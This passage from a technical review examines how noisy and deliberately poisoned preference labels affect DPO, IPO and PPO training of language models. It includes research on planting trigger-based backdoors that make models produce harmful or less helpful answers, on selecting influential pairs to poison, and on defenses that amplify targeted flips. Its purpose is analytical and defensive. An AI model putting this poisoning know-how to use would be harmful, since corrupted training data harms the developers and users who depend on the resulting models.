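Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, used a much simpler labeler. They trained a linear probe on 500 labeled pairs, where the probe is a single layer of weights on a language model's hidden representations. The probe then labeled about 50,000 pairs of existing responses, and they trained policies on those pairs. The probe has the form that Razin and colleagues analyzed, an explicit reward on fixed representations, but the policies learned only from its hard labels, not its scores.

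Some of the labels in this experiment are wrong. The probe agreed with the original labels on only about 58% to 62% of held-out HH-RLHF pairs, 60% to 63% of UltraFeedback pairs and 75% to 80% of Nectar pairs, which means flip rates of roughly 40%, 40% and 20% relative to the original labels. Similar responses tend to get the same wrong label, so the errors aren't random.

With an equal budget of 500 human labels, DPO on 50,000 probe-labeled pairs beat DPO on the 500 original pairs for four of five models. The largest advantage was 47.0% to 28.6%, for a 14-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, the probe-labeled pairs did worse, 27.6% to 30.4%. But the larger dataset also meant more training, which may explain most of the advantage. With the paper's listed batch size of 64 and one pass over the data, 500 pairs allow only about eight training steps, all within a 100-step warm-up in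 which the learning rate is still rising.

In a second, more informative comparison, Galatolo and Beloucif gave the baseline more original labels until it overtook the probe. For four of the five models, this happened between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, which is close to what the rule for random flips predicts. If 40% of labels are wrong, 50,000 pairs are equivalent to 50,000 × (1 − 0.8)² = 2,000 clean ones. With the probe's measured accuracies on HH-RLHF, the prediction ranges from about 1,200 to 2,600. The close match may be partly luck, because the probe's errors aren't independent and the baselines trained for far fewer steps. Even so, 5,000 original labels beat 50,000 probe labels for every model, with a tenth of the training steps.

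Galatolo and Beloucif also compared DPO, IPO and two other methods that train the policy directly, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) and contrastive preference optimization (CPO). KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad. CPO drops the reference policy, and is unrelated to the constrained method that Yang and colleagues also call CPO. The table shows how policies trained on probe labels scored against those trained on 50,000 original or random labels, averaged over the five models. A tie counts as half a win.

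| Method | HH-RLHF, original | Nectar, original | UltraFeedback, original | HH-RLHF, random | Nectar, random | UltraFeedback, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 31% | 25% | 30% | 52% | 57% | 51% |
| IPO | 62% | 57% | 48% | 54% | 20% | 19% |
| Contrastive | 39% | 35% | 39% | 53% | 56% | 53% |
| KTO | 43% | 41% | 25% | 74% | 83% | 71% |

Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels best and DPO worst. In the first three columns, IPO scores highest and DPO lowest, except that KTO falls below DPO on UltraFeedback. The last three columns cast doubt on IPO's tolerance, because on Nectar and UltraFeedback it did much worse with probe labels than with random ones. Random labels give IPO opposing targets that average to zero, so its ideal policy is the reference policy. Scoring below a policy that has learned nothing suggests that IPO training made these models worse.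 The original labels did no better on average, so IPO may appear tolerant only because training had also damaged the baseline. Galatolo and Beloucif used the same learning rate and β for all the methods, which may not have suited IPO.

A small human evaluation also favored IPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, people preferred the IPO policy trained on probe labels to the one trained on the original labels by 76.2% to 19.0%. They also preferred it to the policy trained on random labels, by 52.6% to 26.3%, whereas the language model used as a judge favored the random-label policy. The evaluation divided 250 response pairs among six comparisons, so these figures are imprecise.

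The evidence that DPO does poorly on probe labels looks more reliable, and changing the loss reduced the problem. With the smallest model on HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO trained on probe labels scored 27% against DPO trained on the original labels, again counting ties as half. Label smoothing at 25% raised the score to 43%, and smoothing at 40%, close to the probe's actual error rate, raised it to 46%. Adding smoothing changed neither the labels nor the form of the reward.

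### Which component protects against wrong labels

The evidence is strongest for the loss, because researchers have tested changes to it on labels they knew to be wrong. Two such changes, smoothing and the unbiased loss, need no reward model. Smoothing recovered much of the performance DPO lost to the probe's errors, and the unbiased loss removed DPO's deficit on Golden HH.

An explicit reward model probably resists scattered errors better under the ordinary loss, because it can combine evidence from pairs that reflect the same preference in different words. This is the best available explanation for the cases in which reward models tolerate label noise better than DPO, but the experiments that established it used unflipped labels. Errors can also be found without an explicit reward model. Kong and colleagues used a language model's own probabilities and a few trusted labels to repair labels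 well enough for DPO to match the reward model.

Graded scores seem to add less. They pass the reward model's averaging on to the policy but can't improve on it, and distillation only matched DPO on the helpfulness dialogues. Fresh responses can improve a policy a great deal without making its labels more accurate. They also require the reward model to score text it hasn't seen, where its remaining errors can do more damage.

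## Labels corrupted on purpose

Deliberate corruption is a harder test than random flips because the wrong labels are consistent with each other. Suppose a dataset has 20 preference pairs on each of 50 topics, and every correct label on a topic favors the same kind of answer. If 20 of the 1,000 labels flip at random, the correct labels almost certainly remain the majority on every topic. An attacker who chooses the 20 flips can reverse every label on one topic, and 11 flips (1.1% of the dataset) are enough to make the wrong labels a majority there. A model that averages over similar pairs then learns the wrong preference on that topic.

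Many attacks also use a trigger, a word or phrase that appears in the corrupted prompts. The attacker wants a model that behaves normally until a user's prompt contains the trigger. Every pair that contains the trigger has a flipped label, however small the share of such pairs in the dataset, so averaging over them can't help. An explicit reward model therefore has no obvious advantage over DPO here, unless the second stage of training weakens what the reward model has learned.

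### Half a percent against four percent

The best-known comparison of the two pipelines under attack suggests that DPO is far more fragile than PPO. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train three 7-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's harmlessness data. They concluded that corrupting 0.5% of the pairs (about 212 of 42,537) is enough to implant a trigger for harmful responses, whereas PPO requires at least 4%.

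The 0.5% applies to an attacker who picks the most influential pairs, while the 4% applies to one who picks pairs at random. When Pathmanathan and colleagues attacked DPO by corrupting random pairs, they also had to corrupt 4% to 5% of them, and they acknowledge that DPO was no more vulnerable than PPO to random corruption.

The PPO figure comes from an earlier study by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. The later paper's own experiments include one comparison with PPO, in which the researchers corrupted a random 10% of the pairs for both pipelines. They trained DPO for two epochs, and the reward model and PPO for one epoch each. The two resulting policies were about equally harmful.

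The 0.5% figure also looks somewhat optimistic for the attacker. The table shows how much more harmful the responses of models trained for five epochs with DPO became when the prompt contained the trigger. A reward model trained on clean labels scored the responses.

| Model | 0.5% random | 0.5% selected | 1% selected | 4% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
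| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

Selecting the pairs clearly matters, because corrupting a random 0.5% had almost no effect. But in all three models, corrupting a selected 0.5% had less effect than corrupting a random 4%, and the attacker needed to select about 1% to match or exceed the random 4%. By this measure, selection reduced the number of pairs the attacker had to corrupt by a factor of about four, not eight. GPT-4's ratings of Llama 2 do support the factor of eight. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the model scored 3.42 with a selected 0.5% and 3.43 with a random 4%. But after only two epochs, it scored 2.09 with the selected 0.5%, barely above the 1.99 for random pairs. The attack also worked better with a smaller β.

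Without a trigger, the attacker has to corrupt far more pairs. Flipping the 25% of labels with the most influence did about as much damage to Mistral as flipping a random 50%. Randomly flipping half the labels leaves nothing to learn from, so the damage is probably mostly a failure to learn harmlessness. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider an attack on this scale impractical.

### Whether DPO is weaker or only easier to attack

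Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages help protect it when an attacker chooses which pairs to corrupt. They report that Rando and Tramèr also selected pairs, by the difference in reward between the two responses, and found that this didn't make the attack on PPO more efficient.

Another possible reason DPO looks weaker is that attackers know better which of its labels to flip. An attacker who has a DPO policy trained on clean labels can use it to estimate how influential each pair is. In the two-stage pipeline, a pair affects the reward model, which then affects the policy only through the responses that PPO samples. Pathmanathan and colleagues leave a practical way of finding the most influential pairs for PPO to future work.

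Selecting pairs by their reward difference failed for PPO, which is some evidence that PPO and DPO really do differ, because the reward difference is a reasonable guess at a pair's influence. But it is only a guess, and it concerns influence on the reward model, not on the final policy. A better way to select pairs could eliminate PPO's apparent advantage, even if developers trained their models the same way.

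DPO's apparent weakness also depends on what the attacker knows. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their most influential 0.5% of pairs, but Llama 2's most influential pairs hardly overlapped with those of either model. Selecting pairs by influence may therefore work much less well against a DPO model that the attacker can't inspect.

A fair experiment would start both pipelines from the same language model and give the attacker the best available method for choosing which labels to corrupt in each. The main difficulty is predicting how the altered reward would change the policy that PPO trains. The reward-model stage should be easier, because the fixed gradient shift that Yang and colleagues proved in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* also applies to linear reward models.

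### How many pairs an attacker must add

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* derives bounds on the number of pairs an attacker must add to make each pipeline learn a target policy. The bounds hold when rewards are linear, policies are log-linear, and the attacker knows the whole setup and can write pairs of responses with any difference in features.

Both training losses include an extra penalty of λ/2 times a squared length. For the reward model, this is the length of its weights w. For DPO, it is the distance D = ‖θ − θ₀‖ between the policy's weights and the reference policy's. If the attacker writes the entire dataset, and we ignore rounding and the small error the attacker tolerates, the numbers of pairs are

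two-stage pipeline ≤ λ‖w‖²/0.28

DPO ≈ λD²/0.28,

where w and θ are weights that produce the target policy.

If the reward model and policy use the same features, w equals β(θ − θ₀). At β = 0.1, an attacker then needs at most 1% as many corrupted pairs against the two-stage pipeline as against DPO. DPO's apparent advantage comes from its stronger penalty, which is λ‖w‖²/(2β²) when written in terms of w, or 100 times the reward model's. With equally strong penalties, the two losses are identical and an attacker would need the same number of pairs for both.

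When the attacker adds pairs to n clean ones, the paper combines a lower bound for DPO with an upper bound for the two-stage pipeline. With the same simplifications,

DPO pairs / two-stage pairs ≥ (λD² − 0.28n) / (λ‖w‖² + 2n‖w‖).

The right-hand side grows as the target moves away from the reference policy, so DPO becomes less susceptible relative to the two-stage pipeline. This is the opposite of what the 0.5% figure suggests. The theorem also doesn't show that DPO is more susceptible, because it gives only a lower bound on the ratio. If the right-hand side is less than 1, either pipeline could be easier to attack.

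It is usually less than 1 for realistic numbers. With 10,000 clean pairs, λ = 1, β = 0.1 and shared features, D must exceed about 2,000 before the bound shows that DPO needs more corrupted pairs. Weights that large allow reward differences of about 400, although a difference of 5 corresponds to 99% agreement among labelers. The ordinary DPO loss has no extra penalty, so λ = 0 and the bound is vacuous.

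The theorem covers added pairs, not flipped labels. An attacker who can only flip existing labels has fewer options and may be unable to reach a given target. For log-linear DPO, Yang and colleagues prove in their paper on efficient attacks that reaching the target exactly takes at least

‖g‖/(2β) flips,

where g is the gradient of the loss on the clean data, evaluated at the target policy. This gradient adds up contributions from every pair. Doubling the dataset with similar pairs therefore roughly doubles the minimum number of flips but leaves their share of the data unchanged. Their gradient identity for linear reward models suggests that a similar limit applies there.

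### One attack on five direct methods

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of loss matters when there is no explicit reward model. They trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF with five methods, using a trigger meant to make the model less helpful or less harmless. One method, SimPO, is a variant of DPO without a reference policy. The table compares each attacked model with a clean model trained by the same method. The figures are points on a reward model's scale, averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness.

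| Method | Drop with the trigger | Change without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SLiC | 28.4 | 4.6 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 11.6 |

IPO resisted the trigger best, which Fu and colleagues attribute partly to less overfitting. But its behavior on prompts without the trigger also changed the most. On helpfulness alone, IPO's score fell by 29.5 points with the trigger and changed by 21.4 points without it. Some of the damage may therefore have spread to other prompts rather than been prevented.

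The unbiased loss in rDPO hardly helped. It assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but here the wrong labels are all on examples that contain the trigger.

The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of loss. In a similar attack on UltraFeedback, with every model trained with DPO, the average drop ranged from 13.1 points for OLMo-1B to 33.5 for Qwen-2.5-32B, and larger models weren't consistently safer. This much variation between models is another reason not to compare a DPO percentage with a PPO percentage from a separate study.

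Fu and colleagues also rewrote some chosen responses to mention a particular name, then measured how often the trained model used that name when the trigger was present. The frequency grew roughly exponentially with the share of corrupted pairs. For Llama-3-8B and the name Tesla, their fitted curve gives a frequency of 0.06% with no corruption, 0.25% at 1% corruption, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. They conclude that even a minimal amount of corruption can change a model substantially, but on this curve the first percentage point has very little effect. A study that tests only 1% corruption could therefore miss how vulnerable the model is at 5%.

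The damage can extend beyond the triggers in the training data, because a model can learn a general rule from the corrupted pairs. In another experiment, every prompt stated the current year, and the pairs dated 2024 or 2025 were corrupted. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 on prompts dated 2022 and 2023, and about 27 on those dated 2024 and 2025. For 2026 and 2027, which never appeared in training, it was 28 and 32.

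### Defenses built for random flips

Yang, Xu and Lai showed in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) that a correction for random flips can strengthen a targeted attack. They trained log-linear policies on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset derived from Reddit, using features from a small frozen language model. They flipped 30% of the labels in one of three ways: at random, on the pairs where a flip changes the gradient most, or in a combination chosen to push the policy toward a particular target. They describe this flip rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice.

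The table shows the KL divergence of each policy from the one that ordinary DPO learns from clean labels, measured over sets of 100 candidate responses. WDPO and KLDPO are versions of DPO designed to handle differences between the training data and the data encountered in later use.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Largest-effect flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
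| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| DPO with a weight penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |

Targeted flips caused seven times as much divergence in ordinary DPO as the same number of random flips. Random flips harmed rDPO less than they harmed any other method, but targeted flips harmed it almost four times as much as they harmed ordinary DPO.

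The reason is the factor that makes rDPO work. Flipping a label changes the gradient of the ordinary loss by ∇m, where m is the pair's reward margin. For the unbiased loss, the change is

∇m / (1−2ε),

which is 2.5 times as large at a 30% flip rate. This factor restores the signal that random flips weaken. Targeted flips push the policy in a direction of the attacker's choosing, and the correction multiplies that push by 2.5 as well.

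Dr. DPO fails for a different reason. It gives less weight to labels that conflict with the policy, so once the policy has learned the attacker's labels, Dr. DPO gives less weight to the correct ones.

WDPO and KLDPO ended up almost as far from the clean DPO policy with no flipped labels as they did with flipped ones. Flips therefore barely affect them, but the results don't show that they recover what DPO would learn from clean labels. Divergence from the clean DPO policy also isn't a direct measure of response quality.

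Yang and colleagues' own defense removes the 30% of pairs whose flips could move the gradient most. This cut the divergence to 0.018 when the attacker had flipped exactly those pairs. Against the targeted attack, it slightly increased the divergence, to 0.335, because only 42% of the flipped pairs were among those removed. Adding a penalty that keeps the weights close to the reference policy's lowered the divergence to 0.118, but the penalty alone lowered it to 0.130. In smaller experiments on three datasets with 5% of labels flipped, however, the penalized methods ended up further from the clean policy than undefended DPO did.

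The experiment includes no explicit reward model. But the two pipelines are equivalent in linear models with shared features and the usual KL penalty, so the unbiased loss would amplify a targeted attack on the two-stage pipeline in the same way.

Filters based on training loss can fail too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random flips, most of the pairs with the highest loss had wrong labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested data in which 5% of pairs had a trigger and a flipped label. They removed the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, but this missed most of the corrupted pairs. When the attacker had selected influential pairs, about 60% of the corrupted pairs were among the 10% with the lowest loss, presumably because the model had learned the trigger well.

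### Honest mistakes

The thresholds in these experiments don't apply to honest annotators, who don't pick out the most influential pairs or add triggers to prompts. A dataset with 0.5% honest errors is unusually clean. None of these attacks resembles honest mistakes on close pairs, the kind of flip that damaged margins most in Wu's experiment.

The attacks also give little reason to expect honest labeling mistakes to hurt DPO more than PPO. DPO looked much weaker only when the attacker could choose its most influential pairs to corrupt. When pairs were corrupted at random, which is closer to honest error, the two pipelines did about equally well. The direct evidence for this is a single comparison, which used one corruption rate and included a trigger.

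Honest errors can resemble an attack when they are concentrated. If one labeler handles nearly all the questions on a medical topic and consistently prefers confident answers to correct ones, the flip rate on that topic may approach 100% while the overall rate hardly changes. Neither a reward model nor a DPO policy can average out such errors, because few correct labels on the topic remain. A random audit could easily miss them. If the topic makes up 0.5% of the dataset, a sample of 500 pairs will contain two or three pairs on it on average. Checking a few dozen pairs from each labeler and each topic would be more likely to expose the problem.
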